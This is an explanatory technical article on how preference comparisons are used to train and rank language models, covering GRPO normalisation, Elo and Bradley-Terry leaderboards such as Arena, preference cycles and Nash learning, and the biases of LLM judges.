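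Whether this is a bias depends on the goal. Dr. GRPO optimises the average success rate, so an extra percentage point counts equally on every question. With large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement on a question with success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2.3 times as high at 5% as at 50%. A developer who wants progress on the hardest questions may prefer GRPO's weighting. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of questions to 99%, against 88% for Dr. GRPO, but each question had its own parameter, so learning one couldn't affect another. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* as a way of taking larger steps where the reward changes smoothly.

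Dividing by the standard deviation has made little difference in most experiments with real language models. Ge and colleagues found that the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion. *Magistral* (2025) and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) both report similar results from dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model reached 52.6% accuracy with standard GRPO and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. One exception is *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), where dropping the division raised a measure of how faithfully a model expressed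 its uncertainty by an average of 0.06. Liu and colleagues' own experiments mainly showed that Dr. GRPO shortened incorrect answers, which they attribute to the change in how it treats length.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a further error that neither rule corrects. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. In a group of eight answers with at least one success, the measured success rate is at least 12.5%. A correct answer's advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, is therefore at most 0.875, when it should be 0.95. Correct answers to hard problems get too little credit, and the division rescales this error without removing it.

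### Disputed pairs are not all noise

People who prepare preference data often discard the pairs on which raters disagree, whereas GRPO gets no training signal from groups that are unanimous. Discarding these pairs is reasonable if the disagreement comes from carelessness or from a difference between responses too small to see, but it also makes a judge look better. Removing the hard pairs, which make up a fifth of judge A's test, would raise its agreement from 84% to 90% and hide that it does little better than chance on them.

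Much disagreement has other causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements in human-labelled datasets into ten categories and found that most came from factors such as underspecified requests and differences in response style. If a request says only "explain recursion", for example, raters can't tell whether the user is a child or a programmer, and those who imagine different users may reasonably choose different explanations. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models and LLM judges failed to account for these disagreements.

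Discarding these pairs removes the cases where a model most needs to ask what the user wants or offer more than one kind of answer. It also leaves a larger share of prompts with one accepted answer. A judge tested on the remaining pairs could have high agreement and still favour one group's taste whenever people differ.

If 60 of 100 raters prefer response A and 40 prefer B, the vote count alone doesn't show whether they were unsure or wanted different things. Asking the same people again would help, because unsure raters would often change their answers, while those who wanted different things would mostly repeat them. Training on the pair with its votes would give A a reward only 0.41 higher than B's, instead of treating A as the clear winner. Developers would also need to record who cast each vote to find out whether the 40 who chose B have something in common.

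## Ranking models from head-to-head results

A leaderboard combines many pairwise judgements into one ranking of models. Suppose model A beats model B in 64 of 100 votes, B beats model C in 270 of 300, and A and C never meet. If we rank the models by share of votes won, B comes first with 76.5%, ahead of A with 64%, even though A beat B. B's record looks better because most of its votes were against C, a weak opponent.

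One solution is to give every model the same opponent. With B as a fixed baseline, A has a win rate of 64%, C has 10%, and B counts as 50%. AlpacaEval ranks models this way. A new model needs only one set of comparisons, against the baseline. But in this star design, the other models are compared only through the baseline, so if it is far weaker or stronger than they are, their win rates give little information about their order.

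### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

Elo ratings take account of each opponent's strength. If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected win rate is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

After each vote between models A and B, A's rating changes by $K(S-E)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, $E$ is A's expected score given the two current ratings, and $K$ scales the change. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one because $E$ is lower.

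Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, $K$ is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1016 and 984. B's win then counts as a small upset and earns 17.5 points, so B finishes about 3 points ahead. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead. Giving later results more influence suits chess players, whose strength changes over time, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't improve between votes.

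A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. It uses the same curve as Elo but different units, with one unit of latent quality equal to about 174 Elo points. In the example, A's record of 64 to 36 against B implies a gap of $400\log_{10}(64/36)=100$ points, and B's record of 270 to 30 against C implies a gap of 382. If we set B's rating to 1000, A gets 1100 and C gets 618. The fit also predicts that A would beat C 94% of the time, although they never met. If they did meet and A won only 80% of the time, no ratings could match all three results exactly, so the fitted ratings would only approximate them.

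Adding 500 to ratings of 1,100, 1,000 and 618 gives 1,600, 1,500 and 1,118, but the gaps, the order and every predicted win rate stay the same. The people running a leaderboard therefore have to choose a reference point. Chatbot Arena fixed the rating of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). A rating of 1,100 doesn't show that a model is good, and the same number on two leaderboards can mean different things.

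### How Arena works

Arena launched as Chatbot Arena in May 2023 with Elo ratings and has since switched to Bradley-Terry. Anyone can vote, and voters write their own prompts, so the ranking depends on what they choose to ask. Voting is still blind, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, and the site draws new models after each vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking. By February 2026, Arena had collected more than five million votes.

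The site adjusts how often it draws some models for battles. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, from 2025, gave new models a sampling weight of 5 until they had 3,000 votes, and the top ten models a weight of 3. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives no such weights and describes the chance of drawing a public model as typically uniform, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

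Arena reweights the votes when it fits the ratings. According to its policy, this keeps the ratings unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. How often each pair of models met affects the fitted rating gaps when preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model, and reweighting can correct for this. But it can't make the site's visitors or their prompts representative of other users and their prompts.

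Voters can also declare a tie. Huang and colleagues describe a method that counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie pulls the two models' ratings together.

Voters may also reward style. For its style-controlled rankings, Arena adds features of the responses to the Bradley-Terry model and removes their estimated effect on votes, much as AlpacaEval does with length.

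Each rating has a 95% confidence interval. Since November 2025, Arena has also published a rank spread, which is the range of ranks a model could hold given all the models' intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

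LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the code behind the leaderboards, lists the top ten models in a dataset from July 2025. Grok 4 ranked third with a rating of 1093 and an interval from 1078 to 1108. Its rank spread among these ten was 2 to 8, because only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lay entirely above Grok 4's, while seven of the other nine intervals extended above 1078. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, but its 63-point lead over the tenth model implies that it would beat that model only about 59% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

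Since July 2026, Arena has given new models provisional scores, called AutoEval, before enough people have voted. A reward model trained on millions of past votes predicts how likely the new model's response is to beat a rival's, and this probability is used in place of a human vote. To test this, Arena trained a reward model on data up to April 2026 and scored models released later. The resulting rankings correlated with those from human votes at above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their ratings differed by over 10 points. When the difference is below 5 points, Arena considers the human ranking too uncertain to check against.

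### Private tests and unequal data

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this practice distorts the ranking. They analysed about two million battles involving 243 models and found 27 private Meta models on the site in the weeks before Llama 4's release. Google had 10 over the same three-month period. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be too high, because it probably reflects luck as well as quality.

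Singh and colleagues tested the role of luck by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company still benefits from the noise if it can submit two models and keep the higher score.

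Arena disagrees with Singh and colleagues about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, reporting about 100 points for ten versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. In its own analysis, it found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

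A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such ratings is on average 2.2 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. With only 1,000 votes each, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies of a model would be rated about 22 points too high, equivalent to a win rate of 53% instead of 50%. This small advantage is enough to move a model past several others on a crowded leaderboard.

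Larger gains require versions that really differ. The company then finds a version that Arena's voters really prefer, which Arena considers a useful service. Its usefulness depends on whether those voters' preferences match what other users need. Fresh votes after release remove the effect of luck, but the company has still chosen the version that did best with this audience.

Singh and colleagues also objected that some companies receive far more data than others. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Arena answered that it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and that open models made up 40.9% of its statistics, not 8.8%. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Singh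 and colleagues counted models with downloadable weights separately from fully open-source ones, and estimated that the two groups together received 38.6% of the data.

Companies could use Arena data to train models to do well on Arena. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the experiment didn't measure Arena scores. The experiment does show that a model can improve a lot on Arena-style prompts without becoming much better in general.

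Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies. Arena also denied favouring large companies, noting that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

Arena has since adopted some of the critics' proposals. It now keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had nearly stopped appearing in battles while only 47 were listed as retired. It also marks a score as preliminary if it is based on votes cast before the model's release, until enough new votes come in. But it still lets companies test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before release. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena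 to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to remove to change which model came first. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models' ratings, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. This method can miss a small set of decisive votes, but refitting confirms every change it finds.

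| Source of comparisons | Votes or games removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from the Chatbot Arena data made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places in the ranking. In those votes, one of the two versions had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence on the ranking because the Bradley-Terry model assigns them such a low probability.

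Removing two upsets from a record of several thousand votes typically moves a rating by less than a point, so the top two models must have been almost exactly tied for this to change their order. Their order therefore meant very little, but the result doesn't show that two votes could move a weak model to the top. Basketball rankings were nearly as fragile. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's stability to its expert raters and carefully designed questions, but it also compared only six models, and larger gaps between them would also make the ranking more stable.

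Confidence intervals don't completely solve the problem. Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where the intervals showed a single leader, but removing a small share of the votes brought another model level with it. They recommend collecting voters' confidence as well as their choices, and using prompts that better distinguish between strong models.

### Expert comparisons in GDPval

Arena's visitors can judge a short answer in seconds, but a financial model or a legal memo takes longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has professionals judge such work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours to complete on average. Other experts from the same occupation then compare a model's output with a human professional's, without being told which is which.

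For the main results, each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Since a comparison took more than an hour on average, testing one model required about 2,000 hours of expert work.

The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, and an automatic grader agreed with them on 66%. Agreement among the experts was about the same as among the InstructGPT contractors, even though the tasks were detailed and the raters were qualified.

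Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first results, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. The top figure rose to roughly 74% in later results. The measure counts ties as successes, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50% if any comparisons were tied. If 10% were ties, it would score 55%.

The experts also gave reasons for their choices, which the win rate doesn't capture. GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude did best on the appearance of documents and slides. A client who needs correct calculations might therefore prefer the model with the lower win rate.

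Other evaluators have reused the tasks without human experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used an LLM judge for the comparisons. Three such judges gave the same verdict on 72% to 77% of pairs, but this doesn't measure how often they would agree with professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks models with Elo-style ratings. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the standard Elo scale, a 10-point lead means a 51% expected win rate. The ratings show how models compare with professionals only if the professionals' work is rated on the same scale.

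### When preferences form a cycle

Every method so far gives each model one number, so none can represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Predicting all three results would require $r_A>r_B$, $r_B>r_C$ and $r_C>r_A$, which would make $r_A$ greater than itself.

A cycle can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the models A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair gives all three models the same rating, so it predicts an even split for every pair when the actual split is two to one.

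With a fixed baseline, the ranking then depends entirely on which model is the baseline.

| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C (67%) | A (50%) | B (33%) |
| B | A (67%) | B (50%) | C (33%) |
| C | B (67%) | C (50%) | A (33%) |

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in two LLM judges' verdicts on AlpacaEval's instructions. They showed each judge every pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results. For four sets of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent in this way on 4% to 8.5% of instructions. The share was highest when all three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the share was 21% to 23% for every set. Much of the inconsistency came from the judges' sensitivity to the order of the responses, but some cycles remained in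 GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts when order made no difference.

The cycles largely disappeared in the averages. Across 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no case where GPT-4 Turbo preferred A to B, B to C and C to A overall. The win rates were still not fully consistent with each other. GPT-4 Turbo chose its own responses over GPT-4o's half the time, and GPT-4o's over Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would therefore predict that it would also choose its own responses over Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but the actual figure was 72%.

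Small deviations like this were enough to change the rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time, and pairs of rankings agreed on an average of 61% of positions. Some of these changes probably reflect chance, since models of nearly equal strength can swap places even when the judge is consistent.

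One study compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. With an adjustment for length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. The study also introduced a method that needs fewer comparisons. It first compares a new model with one near the middle of the ranking, then with stronger or weaker ones depending on the result. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 5 match-ups with this method, compared with 19 for a full tournament.

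A full tournament averages over a cycle but doesn't eliminate it, so the ranking still depends on which models take part. In the example with three groups of raters, each model wins half its comparisons. Adding two copies of B raises A's average win rate to 58% and lowers C's to 42%, although the raters' preferences haven't changed. A company could therefore raise or lower its competitors' rankings by releasing many similar models.

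### Treating comparisons as a game

Paul Christiano's *Optimizing with comparisons*, an early post on Arbital, proposes treating comparisons as a game to decide what to optimise when preferences may contain cycles. Two players each choose a response, and the player whose response the rater prefers wins. The solution is the minimax equilibrium, the strategy with the best result against its strongest opponent. This strategy may choose among several responses at random.

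If preferences come from a single score, the equilibrium is to choose the response with the highest score. If preferences form a cycle, as when raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 80%, the equilibrium is a mixture of responses.

| Strategy | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Always B | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Always C | 80% | 30% | 50% |
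| A 1/3, B 1/2, C 1/6 of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every response loses to another, but the equilibrium mixture wins at least half the time against any of them. A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons would give B and C the same rating because they win equally often overall, whereas the mixture gives B three times the probability of C. Copies don't affect this result. If B appeared twice, the two copies together would still make up half the mixture.

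Christiano pointed out that one learning system could play both sides of the game. He argued that the equilibrium is acceptable because no alternative reliably improves on its responses. For any proposed replacement, the original does at least as well against some plausible opponent. He also called it the only solution that could be sensible for preferences of this kind, but noted that it might not be.

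Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned the idea into a training method for language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. The goal is the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi').$$

When both players use $\pi^*$, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this solution is also called a von Neumann winner.

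In Munos and colleagues' main example, the combined preferences of three types of people form a cycle among three responses. If the types are equally common, the equilibrium policy chooses each response a third of the time. If one type is slightly rarer, a reward model gives one response a slightly higher reward, and a policy that maximises reward always chooses it. A tiny shift in the population the other way would make the reward-maximising policy always choose a different response, but the equilibrium policy changes only slightly in both cases.

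This contrast is weaker in practice, because the penalty in RLHF keeps the policy near its starting point when rewards are almost equal. The equilibrium also doesn't always reflect the diversity of preferences. If 51% of people prefer A to B and there are no other responses, it always chooses A, even though the other 49% prefer B.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward, since the opponent changes as the policy learns. Munos and colleagues developed Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the policy plays against a mixture of itself and its starting version, which avoids storing all its earlier versions. They proved that it converges when the policy is a simple table of probabilities, and tested a version for neural networks on summarising text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible source of instability when a policy plays only against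 itself, and presents a more stable method with tests on large language models.

The equilibrium can be used to choose responses, but it is a poor way to rank models. If one model beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium gives that model all the weight and the rest none, so it doesn't rank the others. Xu and colleagues found no complete cycles among 20 models, which suggests that a single rating per model can usually give a reasonable order. Cycles are more of a concern in training, where the policy chooses between responses to one prompt and preferences aren't averaged over many prompts.

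## Comparing and scoring when the judge is a language model

Much of the case for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently. An LLM that scores every response with the same instructions has only one leniency $b_j$ and one stretch $a_j$, so neither can reverse the order of two responses. For a single LLM judge, the case for comparisons therefore depends on whether seeing both responses helps it make finer or more accurate distinctions.

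Changing the judge model can shift scalar scores even when the texts stay the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), several models scored the same 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 below. Replacing the most lenient judge with the harshest would lower the average score by 219 points. A pairwise comparison cancels such a shift, although a new judge may also have different preferences.

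Rewording the instructions can also change the scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) tried three versions of a scoring prompt with two judges. The scores changed with the wording, but the order of the solutions hardly did, with rank correlations above 0.9. However, each solution's score was an average of 64 attempts, and a score from a single attempt would have been less stable.

### The two prompts

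*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses closely matched prompts for scoring and comparison. The scoring prompt contains a user's instruction and one response. The judge is told to check each formatting requirement in turn and finish with a score from 1 to 7. The comparison prompt contains the same instruction and two responses, labelled A and B. The judge is told not to let the order or length of the responses influence it, and to answer A, B, or C for a tie.

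Small differences in prompt wording can affect the results. Landesberg's comparison prompt told GPT-5 not to declare a tie unless the responses were "truly indistinguishable", but the scoring prompt had no equivalent warning. This may partly explain why GPT-5 tied far fewer pairs when comparing than when scoring.

### Few scores and many ties

LLM judges leave most of the 101 possible scores on a 0-to-100 scale unused. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges assess 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in several judging formats. On the 100-point scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 different scores, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five.

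The researchers measured how finely a format separates responses by its number of effective levels, which is 1 divided by the chance that two random responses tie. A judge that used ten scores equally often would tie 10% of pairs, which gives ten effective levels. The table shows the range across the three judges.

| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for first place |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
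| Score from 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |
| Comparison of every pair | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% |

The 100-point scale has twenty times as many scores as the five-point scale but only two to three times as many effective levels. When responses tie for the highest score, best-of-n selection has to pick one at random.

Some judges give most responses the same high score. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, found that GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 61% of 480 responses. In a separate set of 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt, its scores tied in 23 pairs and agreed with GPT-5's preferences in 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 26 pairs included a response from a deliberately unhelpful model. The scores agreed with GPT-5 on all 18 of these, but on only four of the remaining eight.

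Scores can also change when a judge scores the same response again. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges score each response ten times, and at least 20% of the scores differed from the judge's most common score for that response.

### Order bias and the cost of swapping

A judge comparing two responses may favour the one shown first or the one shown second, whatever they contain. The usual test is to show the pair again in the opposite order. A judge that prefers one response should pick it both times. If it picks the same position both times, its verdict depends on the order.

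Gondara and colleagues also measured the size of this position bias. They coded verdicts from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring the first response. Let $q$ be the judge's preference for response X and $b$ its preference for the first position. The verdict is $q+b$ when X comes first and $-q+b$ when X comes second. Half the difference between the two verdicts is therefore $q$, and half their sum is $b$. If the judge strongly prefers X when it comes first (2) but gives a tie when it comes second (0), both $q$ and $b$ are 1.

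Two of the judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, had an average bias of 0.33 towards the second position. The third, Nemotron-30B, had a bias of 0.89 towards the first. When Nemotron compared a response with an identical copy, the result was a tie only 42.3% of the time, compared with more than 95% for the other two.

Order bias also distorted selection. When the judges compared every pair of responses, they always saw the two in list order. Without order bias, each of the four list positions should win about 25% of the time. DeepSeek chose the last response 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron chose the first 67.5% of the time.

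Newer judges have less order bias in some tests. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven LLM judges on 439 pairs. They swapped the order of each pair and also repeated the original prompt, so that they could subtract the verdict changes that occurred without a swap. Order hardly affected the verdicts of the five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

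However, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 changed its preference in 55.6% of pairs in one dataset of long texts when the order of the responses was swapped. Long texts may be harder to compare than the pairs Lukassen and colleagues used, which had a known better response. Some of the changes might also have happened if the judge had seen the same order twice.

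Another common measure of position bias is how far the win rate of the response shown first is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Among 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), this ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The measure can miss unstable verdicts, because a judge that favours the first position on half the pairs and the second on the other half would have a bias of zero, even if every verdict changed with the order.

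Swapping the order of the responses doubles the number of comparisons, and the two verdicts may conflict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that exactly one of the conflicting verdicts is correct, so swapping reveals that the judge is unreliable on that pair but not which response is better. Many researchers count such pairs as ties, which gives judges with more order bias more ties. In *WARP* (2026), judges agreed on 85% to 100% of the pairs where they still had a preference after swapping, but this excludes many of the pairs they found hardest.

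Averaging probabilities keeps more information. Let $p_{ij}$ be the judge's probability that response $i$ is better when $i$ comes first, and $p_{ji}$ its probability that $j$ is better when $j$ comes first. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, combine them as

$$p'_{ij}=\frac{p_{ij}+(1-p_{ji})}{2}.$$

If the judge gives response $i$ a 90% chance of being better when $i$ comes first, but only a 40% chance when $j$ comes first, the two verdicts conflict. The average probability for $i$ is $(0.9+0.4)/2=0.65$, which is still a moderate preference for $i$.

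Evaluators who only need a win rate over many prompts can judge each pair once, in a random order, instead of judging it in both orders. A bias towards one position then cancels on average, though it still affects individual verdicts.

### Planted distractions

Comparing two responses may also make irrelevant differences between them more noticeable. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) reported that LLM judges favoured long and authoritative-sounding responses more strongly when comparing responses than when scoring them separately.

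Tripathi and colleagues tested how style affects the judgements of four open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, with instructions not to change any facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when comparing answers and 9% of the time when scoring them.

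Scores may have changed less than preferences because the scale was coarse. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a judge of speech recordings gave louder and quieter versions the same average score, but preferred the louder version 59.1% of the time when comparing the two directly. A scale that is too coarse to show a bias can also miss a real difference of the same size.

A second experiment by Tripathi and colleagues suggests that coarseness isn't the whole explanation. They wrote prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, and produced answers that broke one, two or all three. The judge usually identified the answer that followed the rules, whether it compared answers or scored them. When the researchers made the rule-breaking answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules. Scoring accuracy barely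 changed.

Scoring works better than comparison for formatting rules, because a judge can check them without seeing another answer. This advantage may not apply to questions about which explanation is clearer or which story is better.

The researchers also rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench to be more assertive. Those models then climbed sharply in a ranking based on pairwise comparisons, while a ranking based on scores changed less.

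Jeong and colleagues propose PREPAIR, in which the judge reasons about each response separately before comparing them. It improved pairwise comparisons on a benchmark designed to mislead judges, and on MT-Bench it was more accurate than scoring each response separately.

### Verdicts on nearly equal responses

When two responses are almost equally good, a judge may pick different winners on different attempts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each, and score every response 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The rate was 23.6% in about half the pairs and 2.9% in the rest.

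The average difference between the two responses' scores was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons amplify differences in quality that don't exist, but the scores support this less than they seem to. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the average scores of two equally good responses would typically differ by about 0.1 after 50 attempts, which is less than either judge's average difference. The study also found no significant difference in scores between the two models that wrote the responses, but gaps in opposite directions cancel in this test, so a judge can consistently prefer one response in each pair even if neither model is better overall.

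Random choices by the judge don't explain all the instability. The order of the responses also varied between attempts, so order bias could have caused some of the changes. Setting the judges to always choose their most probable output reduced the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A language model judge's verdict from a single attempt matched its majority verdict over 50 attempts 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 attempts to raise this to 95%. The test used two small judges and deliberately close pairs, so stronger judges on ordinary pairs may need fewer attempts. Repeating the judgement doesn't correct a consistent bias.

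### Why the studies disagree

Suppose that a judge's scores tie on a share $t$ of pairs, and a tie counts as half a correct answer. On the remaining pairs, the scores are right with probability $s$. Direct comparisons are right with probability $a$ on the pairs where the scores tied, and $c$ on the others. The advantage of comparing is then

$$t\left(a-\tfrac12\right)+(1-t)(c-s).$$

Suppose the scores tie on 40% of pairs and are right on 80% of the rest. Comparisons that are right on $a=65\%$ of the tied pairs and $c=78\%$ of the others gain 4.8 percentage points overall, because resolving ties adds more accuracy than they lose on the other pairs. If planted distractions lower $a$ to 45% and $c$ to 60%, comparisons do 14 points worse than the scores. The formula assumes that one response in each pair is better, so it doesn't cover pairs where the two are equally good and a tie is the right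 answer.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) shows how much the tie rate matters. The study tested 12 open-weight models with three kinds of prompt. The models scored replies to hate speech on four qualities, including coherence, and also compared pairs of replies directly. The researchers then converted the scores into verdicts on the same pairs. Overall, agreement with experts didn't differ significantly between scoring and direct comparison, either for replies to the same message ($p=0.073$) or for replies to different messages ($p=0.188$).

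This average combines two very different groups of judges. The table shows how closely five models agreed with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, on the coherence of replies to the same message when the models' prompts contained no examples.

| Judge | Direct comparisons | Verdicts from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.245 | 0.353 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.207 | 0.305 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.214 | 0.284 |
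| Command R+ 104B | 0.205 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.181 | 0.000 |

Six of the 12 models did better with scores and six with comparisons. In the second group, the scores had no useful agreement with the experts, often because a model gave every reply the same score. Scoring therefore worked better than comparison for the models that used the range of the scale.

The reference labels may have favoured scoring. The experts had scored the replies but had not compared them, so the researchers derived the correct verdict for each pair from the scores. About half of these verdicts were ties, and experts who compared the replies directly might have preferred one reply in many of the tied pairs.

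Stronger judges seem to gain more from comparing responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's best accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better one is known, was 90.5% when choosing a winner and 88.0% when scoring responses separately. Prometheus-2-7B, a much smaller judge, reached 75.4% on MT-Bench when choosing a winner and 81.6% when scoring separately. The researchers suggest that a judge needs to be more capable to make use of seeing both responses.

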